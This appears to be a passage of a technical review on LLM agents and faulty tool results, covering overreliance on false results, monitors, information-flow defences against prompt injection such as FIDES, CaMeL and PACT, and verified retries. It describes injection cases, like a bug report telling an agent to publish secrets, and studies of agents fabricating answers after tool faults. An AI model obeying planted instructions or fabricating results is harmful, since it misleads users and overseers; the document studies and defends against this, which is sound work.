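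One version of the color-code task in Bronder's study wrapped the tool result in extra fields, including one that marked it as unchecked. Claude Opus 5 adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 without the wrapper, but its use of correct codes fell from 11 of 12 trials to 3 of 12. The sample is small and the wrapper changed several things at once, but the wrapper made the model more reluctant to use codes without making it better at telling true ones from false ones.

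Numerical labels are easier to evaluate because probability theory gives a correct response. Suppose an adviser picks the right one of four options with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. By Bayes' rule, the advice should multiply the odds of the recommended option against any other by 3r/(1 − r). At r = 0.25 this equals 1, so the model should ignore the advice. At r = 0 the model should rule the recommended option out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models such advice, and both moved substantially towards the recommended option at r = 0.25 and even at r = 0.

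Models also differ in how strongly they respond to a source's stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. A reliability label tuned for one model may therefore have little effect on another. Following a source with a good record is not in itself a mistake.

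Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, argue that a source's label should affect a model's confidence and whether it searches further, but not its verdict on the evidence. They swapped the "HIGH" and "LOW" labels without changing the text. Confidence and search moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the swap also changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models.

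Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information". A different policy might accept such a change after a source loses its good label. Other changes reversed the verdict. In one case, raising one source's label changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", with 95% confidence both times. A wrong or outdated label can therefore introduce an error.

### How much the remedies help

The table compares remedies that researchers tested on wrong or failed tool results. The figures for fabricated answers are from Kaynar and colleagues, and the rest are from the overreliance study. The post-training and steering rows each show one of that method's more favorable results.

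| Remedy | Error measured | Before | After | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to verify conflicting results | Adoption, web search | 75.4% | 70.0% | Unchanged at 94.2% with correct results |
| The same instruction | Adoption, code executor | 40.2% | 30.4% | 99.8% to 99.9% with correct results |
| Tell the agent to compare results with its own knowledge | Adoption, web search | 75.4% | 67.6% | 94.2% to 90.9% with correct results |
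| "Low" label and an instruction to consider it | Adoption, web search | 75.4% | 70.3% | Not measured |
| Post-training on preferred answers, Qwen3-30B | Adoption, web search | 83.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% to 91.1% with correct results |
| Activation steering, Qwen3-30B | Adoption, code executor | 58% | 45% | Unchanged at 100% with correct results |
| Tell the agent not to fabricate | Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 13.7% | 45.6% to 44.9% of faulted runs |
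| Monitoring model with code checks | Fabricated answers | 17.3% | 10.8% | 45.6% to 56.3% of faulted runs |

The averages for the prompts hide large differences between models. In web search, the instruction to verify clearly reduced adoption for GPT-OSS-20B and Muse-Glimmer-30B but had no clear effect on the other four models.

The most consistent method of post-training (further training of an existing model) used pairs of responses to the same false result and trained models to prefer the one that did not adopt it. This lowered adoption of false results in all three models tested, by between 1.1 and 4.7 points. Training on examples of successful runs did worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, it raised adoption by about 12 points and lowered accuracy when tool results were correct by 11 points. These training runs were small, with at most a few hundred examples or questions per method, so they are weak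 evidence of what a developer could achieve at full scale.

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it generates text. A simple classifier could use these signals to distinguish correct tool results from wrong ones almost perfectly, even when the model had accepted both. The researchers then pushed the signals in the direction associated with wrong results. A mild push helped Qwen3-30B, but the strongest push cut its accuracy from 100% to 10% when the results were correct. In Gemma-4-31B, a mild push lowered adoption slightly but also reduced accuracy when the results were wrong.

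Kaynar and colleagues tested a second, stronger model as a monitor that can intervene after an error appears. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code also checks whether the stated values appear in the tool results and recomputes simple totals. The monitor can ask the agent to revise its answer but does not block it. An early version that asked a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

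The improved monitor lowered fabrication on partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A truncated result contains no error message to trigger the monitor. The code check also misses truncation, because a total computed from half of the rows matches the rows the agent received.

### Why studies of prompting seem to disagree

The overreliance study found that models adopted wrong results less often when instructed to verify. But Kraishan found no effect from adding a line that asked agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Agents detected 60.6% of silent failures without the line and 59.6% with it.

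Kraishan's instruction was a general request to check, while the search prompt in the overreliance study instructed the agent to send a substantively different query and look for independent evidence when a result conflicted with its knowledge. Kraishan also measured whether the agent wrote about a problem, whereas the overreliance study measured whether the false content reached the final answer. Kraishan tested the instruction on only two versions of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result does not show that prompts for checking never work.

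The availability of clean evidence can't explain why only the second prompt helped. Later calls returned clean results in Kraishan's trials, whereas repeated searches in the overreliance study kept returning the same false answer. This left the agent with little to check the answer against, so the verification prompt might have a larger effect where the agent can reach an independent source. In the arithmetic test, the executor altered every number it printed, so an agent could expose the fault by asking it for a sum with a known answer.

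Tao and Yin show why studies of verification prompts also need to test an ordinary second attempt. When only the first relevant tool result was wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks with one attempt and 100% with a second attempt from scratch, which could read correct data without any instruction to look for errors. Telling the model to verify its first answer produced 90%, and giving it a longer checklist produced 97%.

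The automatic scoring may have made the verification prompt look worse than it was. On a separate set of 20 tasks, human graders raised its score from 80% to 100%, the same as the second attempt's. The experiment therefore shows that another chance to read clean data can account for the improvement, but not that verification instructions are harmful.

An instruction to be honest also works only if the agent notices a problem. Kaynar and colleagues' honesty prompt reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data, where the fabrication rate was 38% without the prompt and 40% with it. The agent may not have noticed that data was missing, in which case it had no reason to report it.

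The best result came when the model had a reliable second source. Before the main experiments, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a separate tool that always returned the correct color code, and invited the model to use it. The model called the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code, even though 96 of the trials contained one.

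## Labels that record where data came from and limit its use

Showing a model a reliability label does little to make it reject false results. A runtime can instead use the labels to decide which actions to allow. Information-flow control, a long-standing method in computer security, does this by giving every value a label and combining the labels by a fixed rule when values mix. The runtime then checks the labels before each sensitive action.

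In 1976 Dorothy Denning described the general form, in which labels are ordered by how restrictive they are and form a lattice. When data with two different labels is combined, the result gets the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. A public report therefore becomes secret when someone pastes a secret paragraph into it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba published the counterpart for integrity, in which low-integrity data must not influence anything that requires higher integrity. For example, text from a public web form could not change a payroll record.

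The simplest labels for agents mark data as either trusted or untrusted, and any mixture that contains untrusted data is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer version, in which the label lists everyone who could have written to the data. If Ana and Ben can write to one file, and Ben and Chloe to another, a text that draws on both gets the label {Ana, Ben, Chloe}. Secrecy labels list the permitted readers instead, and combining them keeps only the names on both lists. If Ana and Ben can read one file, and Ben and Chloe the other, only Ben can read the combined text.

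The combining rule is harder to apply to an LLM. In an ordinary program, the runtime can track each variable from line to line. But an LLM processes its whole context at once, and the runtime cannot determine which parts shaped the output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the output gets the combined label of the whole context.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the main model

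Under that assumption, an ordinary agent soon loses most of its abilities. Once it has read one email from a stranger, its context is untrusted, and so is every call it proposes afterwards. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to keep such text out of the main model's context. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

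1. The main model requests the emails. The tool returns them with labels that mark the text from outsiders as untrusted.
2. The runtime compares these labels with the label of the context, which is still trusted. It stores each untrusted value under a variable name, such as #read_emails_0, and gives the main model only the name.
3. The main model asks a quarantined model, a separate model without tools, to summarize the variable. The runtime passes the hidden text to the quarantined model and stores the summary in a new variable, also with an untrusted label.
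4. The main model requests a message to the colleague and gives the new variable as the text. The runtime inserts the summary and checks the labels before it sends anything. The policy can require that the decision to send and the recipient come from a trusted context, while allowing untrusted text in the message.

An instruction planted in one of the emails reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

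In some tasks, the main model's next step depends on the hidden text. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer, which carries only one bit, and block free text, which could contain new instructions.

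FIDES also checks secrecy. Before a tool sends information out, the runtime confirms that everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the data. This limits the damage if an attacker influences a call.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The FIDES documentation uses the example of the bug report mentioned earlier, which asks the agent to publish the project's secrets. With hiding switched off, the main model reads the report and may obey it. The runtime lets the model open the secrets file but labels the contents private, which makes the context private too. The tool that posts public comments accepts only public contexts, so the runtime blocks the post even if the model doesn't recognize the attack.

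Developers can have the runtime refuse such a call or ask a person to approve it. They can also run FIDES without enforcement at first, to see how much legitimate work the labels would block.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

In FIDES, the main model chooses its next call after each result, whereas CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any outside data arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the earlier system works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as code in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the code and calls the tools. When the plan needs a fact from an email or a web page, a quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a variable whose value the privileged model never reads.

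This protects the control flow (which tools run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass from one call to the next). For example, if someone has changed Bob's address in the meeting notes, the plan "find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him the report" stays the same, but the report goes to the wrong person.

CaMeL attaches a record, called a capability, to each value. The record lists the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the arguments and their capabilities against the tool's policy, which returns "allow" or "deny". For example, the policy for sending email could require the recipient's address to come from the user or the company directory.

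The protection depends on those policies. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that developers write them tool by tool, so a mistake in one policy leaves a gap that a single rule for all data would avoid. A fixed plan is also less suited to some tasks, such as learning to use a service from its documentation, where the agent has to take new instructions from what it reads.

### PACT: one label per call or one per argument

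A tool call often mixes trusted and untrusted arguments, and the result of a check depends on whether the runtime judges them together. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, built PACT to judge each argument separately. PACT records three things about every value: the set of its origins O, its trust level τ, and the set of open obligations B, which are checks that someone still has to carry out. When two values combine, PACT merges the records:

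merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps every origin and every open obligation, and takes the lower trust level. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are external, tool output, user and trusted.

In PACT, each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. For example, recipients and web addresses are targets, and the body of an email is content. Before a call, PACT checks that each value has at least the trust level the contract requires for its argument, does not come from a forbidden origin, and has no open obligations. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call.

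Suppose a user types an account number and asks the agent to pay the amount on an emailed invoice. The recipient has the record ⟨{user}, user, ∅⟩, and the amount has the record ⟨{email}, external, ∅⟩. If the runtime uses one label for the whole call, it merges these records into ⟨{user, email}, external, ∅⟩.

A single trust threshold cannot separate this legitimate payment from one in which the email also supplied the account number, because both have the same merged trust level. The runtime blocks both if the payment tool requires the user level and allows both if the tool accepts the external level.

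With one label per argument, the contract can require the user level for the recipient and accept the external level for the amount. This allows the legitimate payment and blocks the attacker's account number, but an inflated amount would still pass. None of PACT's six roles obviously fits an amount, so whoever writes the contract has to decide how much protection it needs. The contract could, for example, require the amount to match the purchase order in the company's records.

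| Case | One label, user level required | One label, external level accepted | Per argument, external amount accepted | Per argument, amount must match the purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's recipient, correct amount | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recipient taken from the email | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| User's recipient, inflated amount | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

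Fan and colleagues tested this idea on 17 scenarios with correct labels supplied in advance. PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. Their version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. Their version of FIDES blocked some legitimate actions and allowed some attacks.

Fan and colleagues wrote these simplified versions to represent checks on whole calls. The original systems can be more precise. Costa and colleagues explicitly allow a trusted recipient alongside an untrusted message, and CaMeL's policies receive the capabilities of each argument. The test therefore supports labelling arguments separately more than it supports choosing PACT over the other two systems.

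### Why a summary of untrusted text stays untrusted

A quarantined model can shorten a text, translate it or turn it into a table, but its output may still contain what an attacker wrote. For example, a faithful summary of a fraudulent invoice includes the fraudulent account number. In SPA, the agent system by Girrens and Wang, the quarantined model's output therefore inherits the combined label of its inputs. Without this rule, an attacker could remove a value's label by having the agent summarize it.

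Untrusted text can also influence an action without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose a plan issues a standard refund if an email reports that an order arrived late. The refund call may contain nothing from the email, but the email determines whether the refund is issued. SPA covers this by adding the condition's label to every step inside the condition.

SPA can apply these rules before the plan runs because its planner writes the complete plan in advance, in a small language with six kinds of step. A checker examines the labels and rejects the plan if any call would violate the policy. The planner gets no second attempt, because the checker's feedback could help it reshape an unsafe plan until it passed.

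FIDES's formal guarantee is weaker on this point. It covers secrets that move directly into a call, but an observer may still learn something about them by seeing which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive to prevent all such inferences, because that would forbid most outgoing calls after the agent had read anything secret.

### Tools that nobody has labelled

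Labels require work from developers, and most existing tools have none. Microsoft treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted by default, which can block useful work. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead treats such output as unknown until it matters whether the output is trusted.

APPA's label for a run records what the runtime has established so far and lists the sources whose status is still open. An unlabelled tool adds an entry to the list. The agent can keep working with the data until it proposes a sensitive action, such as sending a file to a customer, that depends on the missing information. The runtime then calls a function the developer registered to classify that source. The developer also sets the highest trust level and the widest group of readers that the function may assign. If no function applies or the function fails, the runtime blocks the action.

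The scheme does not rank unknown between trusted and untrusted, so a runtime cannot accept an unknown source as "better than untrusted". A company can introduce labels gradually, starting with the tools that feed its most sensitive actions. The scheme also moves the risk to the classifying functions. If one of them assigns too much trust, untrusted data can receive a trust label as high as the developer's limit allows.

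APPA also checks what a call would add to the context. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A runtime that checked only the agent's current label would permit the call, because the context contains no secrets yet. APPA adds the ledger's declared label first, so the check fails before the tool reads or sends anything.

### What the defences stopped and what they cost

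Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a suite of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. Costa and colleagues paired its 97 user tasks with 36 attack goals and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks, and never against FIDES with the checks on. The 21 attacks succeeded because the main model could choose to open the hidden variables.

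That zero comes from a manual review, in which the researchers excluded three attacks against FIDES that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successful. The excluded cases included actions that the policy permitted and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. The researchers had also marked as untrusted every data field that an attack in the suite used. Developers can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so their labels may miss some.

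The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, FIDES completed an average of 50% of the tasks, while the ordinary agent averaged 42% with the same kind of checks and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variable names, but most were intended. For example, many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

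Fan and colleagues ran AgentDojo with five other models and 27 attack goals, using their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL. PACT generated its contracts and inferred the origins of data automatically. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share of attacks stopped.

| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% / 92.6% | 19.6% / 88.9% | 11.3% / 100% | 18.6% / 100% |
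| Qwen-plus | 60.8% / 88.9% | 59.8% / 85.2% | 29.9% / 100% | 45.4% / 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 96.3% | 50.5% / 96.3% | 29.9% / 100% | 38.1% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 96.3% | 48.5% / 96.3% | 28.9% / 100% | 42.3% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 88.9% | 55.7% / 88.9% | 30.9% / 100% | 46.4% / 100% |

PACT's security with Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its results table. With 27 attack goals, that is a difference of one attack. Even without a defence, only one to three attacks succeed against the models.

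The systems differ more in how many tasks they complete. PACT's completion rate was 7 to 16 points higher than CaMeL's. It was 4 to 15 points lower than an undefended agent's, except with Qwen-turbo. Part of this loss comes from errors in the automatic labelling. On 20 real tools, PACT assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct origin to 77.4% of values.

Two of the results conflict with other accounts. In Fan and colleagues' tests, FIDES stopped no more attacks than having no defence, whereas Costa and colleagues found that it stopped them all. Differences in labels and policies are the most likely cause. CaMeL also roughly halved the number of completed tasks with GPT-4o-mini, whereas *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in CaMeL's original evaluation it eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance.

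SPA's label checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but they also lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this loss to legitimate plans that pass outside data to actions that require higher-integrity data.

AgentDojo is also becoming too easy as a security test. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out because current frontier models resist its attacks without any defence. They tested three models from 2026 on two other suites, the second of which they designed themselves. APPA allowed no attacks in 1,320 runs, and it completed 64% to 77% of tasks in the first suite and 87% to 91% in the second. With their FIDES configurations, attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs in the second suite. They acknowledge that the policies they gave FIDES did not express several of that suite's rules, such as the exact recipients allowed, so these attack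 rates are for FIDES with incomplete policies.

### Label creep

The tasks are lost because restrictive labels spread every time data mixes, and the ordinary rules never remove them. In Clark Weissman's 1969 access-control scheme, a public dictionary became secret if someone consulted it while writing a secret report. In an agent, one web page can make the rest of the run untrusted, including steps unrelated to the page. Researchers call this label creep. Once nearly everything has the same label, the runtime can no longer use that label to make decisions.

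One remedy is to keep the page out of the main context. APPA can start a temporary copy of the agent, let it read the page, and accept from it only a few fields in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The runtime then discards the copy's context. Without these temporary copies, one agent in APPA's tests completed 56.5% of the tasks in the second suite instead of 88%.

Another remedy is to work out which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text as it generates each new word. Sightline processes a recorded call once and measures how strongly the output attended to each input. A classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts whether the output used that input. The classifier is needed because a model can attend to an input without using it.

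The reverse error, removing a label that should have been kept, is more dangerous. Xu and colleagues prove that an input that receives little attention can still decide the output, so any method that removes labels because attention is low will sometimes make this error. To limit how often this happens, Sightline lets the user choose an acceptable miss rate and sets its threshold using examples with known answers.

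Xu and colleagues replayed tool calls from AgentDojo runs in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, was under attack. They compared methods for removing unnecessary labels on 120 steps, allowing a miss rate of up to 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the genuine influences. The next best method removed 38.3%, and the other six removed at most 15.7%. A policy that then blocked every consequential call with an untrusted label stopped all 34 attack calls.

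Zero failures in 34 calls does not establish that such a policy is safe, because the true failure rate could still be about 8%. The limit on misses is also an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the examples used to set the threshold, whereas an attacker can try to produce cases that do not. For an action that is hard to reverse, a developer may therefore prefer to keep the unnecessary labels.

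### Endorsement

Sometimes an agent has good reason to act on untrusted data. Endorsement allows this by raising a value's integrity label for a particular purpose after the value passes a defined check. The purchase-order match in the payment example could be such a check. In PACT, a successful check produces a certificate that lists the requirement it satisfies, the procedure that performed the check, the argument roles it covers and the highest trust level it can confer. The value keeps the record of its origins, so a later reader can still see that the amount came from an email.

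The main model must not be able to influence the component that performs the check. If the model could declare a text trusted, an attacker would only need to persuade it to do so, and the labels would offer no more protection than the model's own judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore treats the model as an untrusted component. The policy, the labels and the code that updates them belong to the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The model may request an endorsement, but other software must decide whether to grant it.

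Replacing that software with a second model would be unsafe, because an attacker can also write text aimed at the second model. APPA lets a model, a person or a fixed rule approve an exception, but the developer sets in advance what each may approve. Each approval covers one exact call and expires after use, so an agent cannot use permission for one payment to make another. The approval leaves the labels unchanged, so it is not endorsement in the strict sense.

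Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval prompts start to confirm them without reading. A runtime that asks only about calls that violate a policy will interrupt people less often, but label creep increases the number of such calls.

A digital signature can prove that a maintainer published some documentation, but the documentation may still be wrong or unsafe to follow. A fixed format ensures that a severity level is "low", "medium" or "high", but a manipulated model can still choose the wrong one. Kravchenko and colleagues treat a fixed-format answer like this as untrusted unless the developer explicitly accepts it.

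### Labels and truth

None of these labels records whether a value is correct. An attacker's email can make the quarantined model in FIDES return an empty summary, and the runtime will still send it to the colleague because the policy allows untrusted text in the message. PACT likewise does not protect against harmful text in an argument that is allowed to contain outside content, or against a model that picks the wrong tool using only trusted values. A runtime needs postconditions to test whether an action had the right result.

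A record of where data came from does not show whether the data supports a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates the data that influenced a decision from the evidence that justifies it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The survey represents a run as a graph that links documents, tool calls, memory entries and claims. It catalogues 26 benchmarks and datasets. Some test whether an agent resists planted instructions or cites its sources correctly, but none tests the complete chain from a piece of data's source to the claim it is supposed to support. The survey collected its material by following citations from fifteen starting works, so a benchmark that tests the complete chain may exist outside that network.

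## When a tool result may change the state of a task

An integrity label can show that no outsider influenced a payment service's reply, but the payment may still not have gone through. A runtime should therefore not copy such a reply into the task state automatically. The reply to a call and the call's actual effect can differ in several ways:

- The service accepted the request but has not carried it out, perhaps because the payment is waiting in a queue.
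- The service carried out part of the request. For example, a batch of ten database rows may stop after five.
- The service acted twice, because the network delivered the request twice or the agent sent it again after losing the reply.
- The agent never made the call, and the "result" is text that the model or an outsider wrote.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a tool as atomic if its response r faithfully describes the change from the old state of the world S to the new state S′, written r ≡ (S → S′). Many services that agents call over a network don't meet this definition.

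### ToolGate: one condition before the call and one after

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that checks every tool result before admitting it to the task state. The design draws on Hoare logic, a 1969 method for reasoning about programs. Each tool t has a contract {P_t} t {Q_t}, in which the precondition P_t must hold before the call and the postcondition Q_t must hold before the runtime accepts the result. The trusted state S is a table of entries, each with a key, a value and a type.

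Take a tool that issues refunds. One step runs as follows:

1. The model signals that it needs a tool. ToolGate searches the available tools for a few candidates and ranks them.
2. The runtime removes every candidate whose precondition does not hold in S. The refund tool might require a verified order number in S, which would rule it out if the model had only invented one.
3. The runtime picks one of the remaining tools at random, favoring those with a higher rank, and calls it.
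4. The runtime checks that the result r_t is well formed and that S and r_t together satisfy Q_t. For example, the refund must not exceed the order total in S.
5. If the result passes, the runtime updates S and adds the result to the model's context. If it fails, the runtime discards the result and leaves S unchanged.

Discarding a failed result keeps it from misleading later steps, but may also withhold an error message that would have helped the model correct its next call.

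ToolGate was tested with four models on ToolBench, which contains more than 16,000 APIs, and on MCP-Universe, which uses more realistic services. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 85.5% to 93.0% of tasks in ToolBench's three groups, compared with 82.8% to 90.5% for ToolChain*, the strongest rival method. The next table shows how much each check contributed on MCP-Universe, measured by the percentage of tasks GPT-5.2 completed.

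| Method | Navigation | Code repositories | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolChain* | 30.0 | 39.4 | 85.0 | 51.5 |
| ToolGate without contracts | 19.5 | 26.8 | 66.5 | 37.6 |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 31.0 | 41.5 | 85.0 | 52.5 |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 25.5 | 33.5 | 79.6 | 46.2 |
| Full ToolGate | 35.5 | 45.5 | 90.0 | 57.0 |

Removing the postconditions did more damage than removing the preconditions. On MCP-Universe, preconditions stopped 17.6% of attempted calls, most often because the model had invented a value. Postconditions rejected another 11.8%, mostly because the result was empty.

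These results support the contracts, with some caveats. The main repository scores move in steps of about three points, which suggests 33 tasks. If so, ToolGate leads ToolChain* there by two tasks. The paper does not report how many rejected results were correct or how many accepted ones were wrong. Its conclusion also describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate when models should refuse to call tools, which matches neither the method nor the experiments.

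ToolGate's postconditions check the reply only against the stored state S, not the outside world, so a well-formed reply about a payment that never happened could pass. Rejecting a reply also does not undo the action. If a payment succeeds but the reply is malformed, S stays the same even though the money has gone.

### Reading the service before trying again

As a remedy, Mansoor and colleagues propose reading the service's own records. Their postcondition applies to the state of the world after the call. For an invoice, it requires that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists would accept a half-written one.

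Their software wraps each tool call and sends it with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. If the reply is ambiguous, such as a timeout, the wrapper waits and then reads the service's state. This check has three possible outcomes:

- **True:** the action has taken effect, so the wrapper reports success.
- **False:** the action has not taken effect, so the wrapper sends the request again with the same key.
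- **Unknown:** the state is inconclusive, perhaps because updates take time to appear, so the wrapper checks again.

The published algorithm accepts a clear success reply without checking it, although the paper warns that a service may return a success code after completing only part of a request. The algorithm also reports failure when its attempts run out, even if the last check was inconclusive. A runtime can avoid this second error by keeping "unknown" as a separate status.

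Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator. In one task, the agent activated a customer account and sent a welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. Each figure in the table covers 25 runs and shows the rate without the wrapper, then with it. At the highest fault level, the simulator's fault probabilities included 35% for timeouts and 25% for delayed updates.

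| Task | Fault level | Task succeeded | Run had a duplicate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

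The final state alone is a poor measure. In the invoice rows, the agent without the wrapper nearly always succeeded but often repeated writes. However, this agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the table overstates how much the wrapper would help a careful agent.

A separate test at the medium fault level suggests that the benefit comes from checking. Task success was about 58% with blind retries, 80% when the wrapper checked but never retried, and 72% when it checked before retrying.

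The main burden falls on developers, who have to write a postcondition for each kind of action. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured the runtime overhead of a similar wrapper with four newer models. The average number of tool calls stayed at 8.7 per run, and token use rose by about 1%.

The wrapper's benefit was also small. Claude Opus 5.5 did every action exactly once in 77% of runs with a fault, both with and without the wrapper. For the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the share rose from 59% to 62% with the wrapper. The strongest models already check before retrying, and an immediate check can't prevent most of their remaining errors.

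### A payment that times out

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay €480 for invoice 7731. The runtime first records an operation ID, the recipient, the amount and the status "pending" in the task state. It then sends the payment request and receives no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, the payment may have gone through without a reply, or the request may still be in a queue.

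The runtime changes the status to "unknown" and queries the payment ledger for the operation ID:

- If the ledger shows one completed payment with the right recipient and amount, the runtime sets the status to "paid" and stores the ledger entry as evidence. It does not pay again. The same kind of query can later help to establish that the whole task is finished.
- If the entry shows €48, the postcondition fails. Sending another €480 would make matters worse, so the runtime refers the case to a person.
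- If the ledger does not respond, the status remains "unknown".
- If the ledger has no entry, the payment may have failed or may still be on its way. A request that leaves the queue at 12:01:30 would become a second payment if the runtime had already retried at 12:00:40.

Li proves that checking the ledger cannot always settle the last case. Suppose a recovery policy always completes the payment within a time T when the original request was lost, which requires sending the payment again within that time. If the original request was only delayed, but by longer than T plus the ledger's reporting lag λ, the runtime can observe nothing before retrying that distinguishes this from a lost request. It therefore retries, and the supplier is paid twice.

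A guaranteed limit on the delay solves the problem. If no request can take effect more than Δ after the runtime sends it, the runtime can wait for Δ + λ and then read the ledger. With a limit of 90 seconds and a lag of 30 seconds, it would read at 12:02:00 and could safely retry if it still found no entry.

The general rule in *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) permits a retry if either the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key has no further effect, or the evidence shows that the original request has not taken effect and no longer can. An empty ledger alone meets neither condition. The service's guarantee can also expire. In the paper's tests, the stated contract kept keys for 24 hours.

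The runtime should store the key itself, because some models choose the wrong one. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the correct key every time.

### When an immediate check is not enough

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56%. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74%. In that case the agent sees an ordinary success reply and has no reason to check, so only a key sent with the first request can prevent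 the duplicate.

Waiting before resending a request did not prevent duplicates when the agent had no known limit on how long the request could take. In 123 runs with a delayed request, the agent waited at least a minute before sending it again, and all of them produced a duplicate. In nearly all of these runs, the agent had waited for the service's documented reporting lag but had not allowed for the time the request itself could take.

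Agents created fewer duplicates when they had no way to read the service's records (13%) than when they could read them (28% to 31%). Agents that could not check usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew what had happened, while the others read the records too early and trusted what they found.

Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents sent a delayed request again with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, using keys led to the correct result in 92% of runs and took less than one simulated minute on average. Waiting up to an hour before checking led to the correct result in 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes per run.

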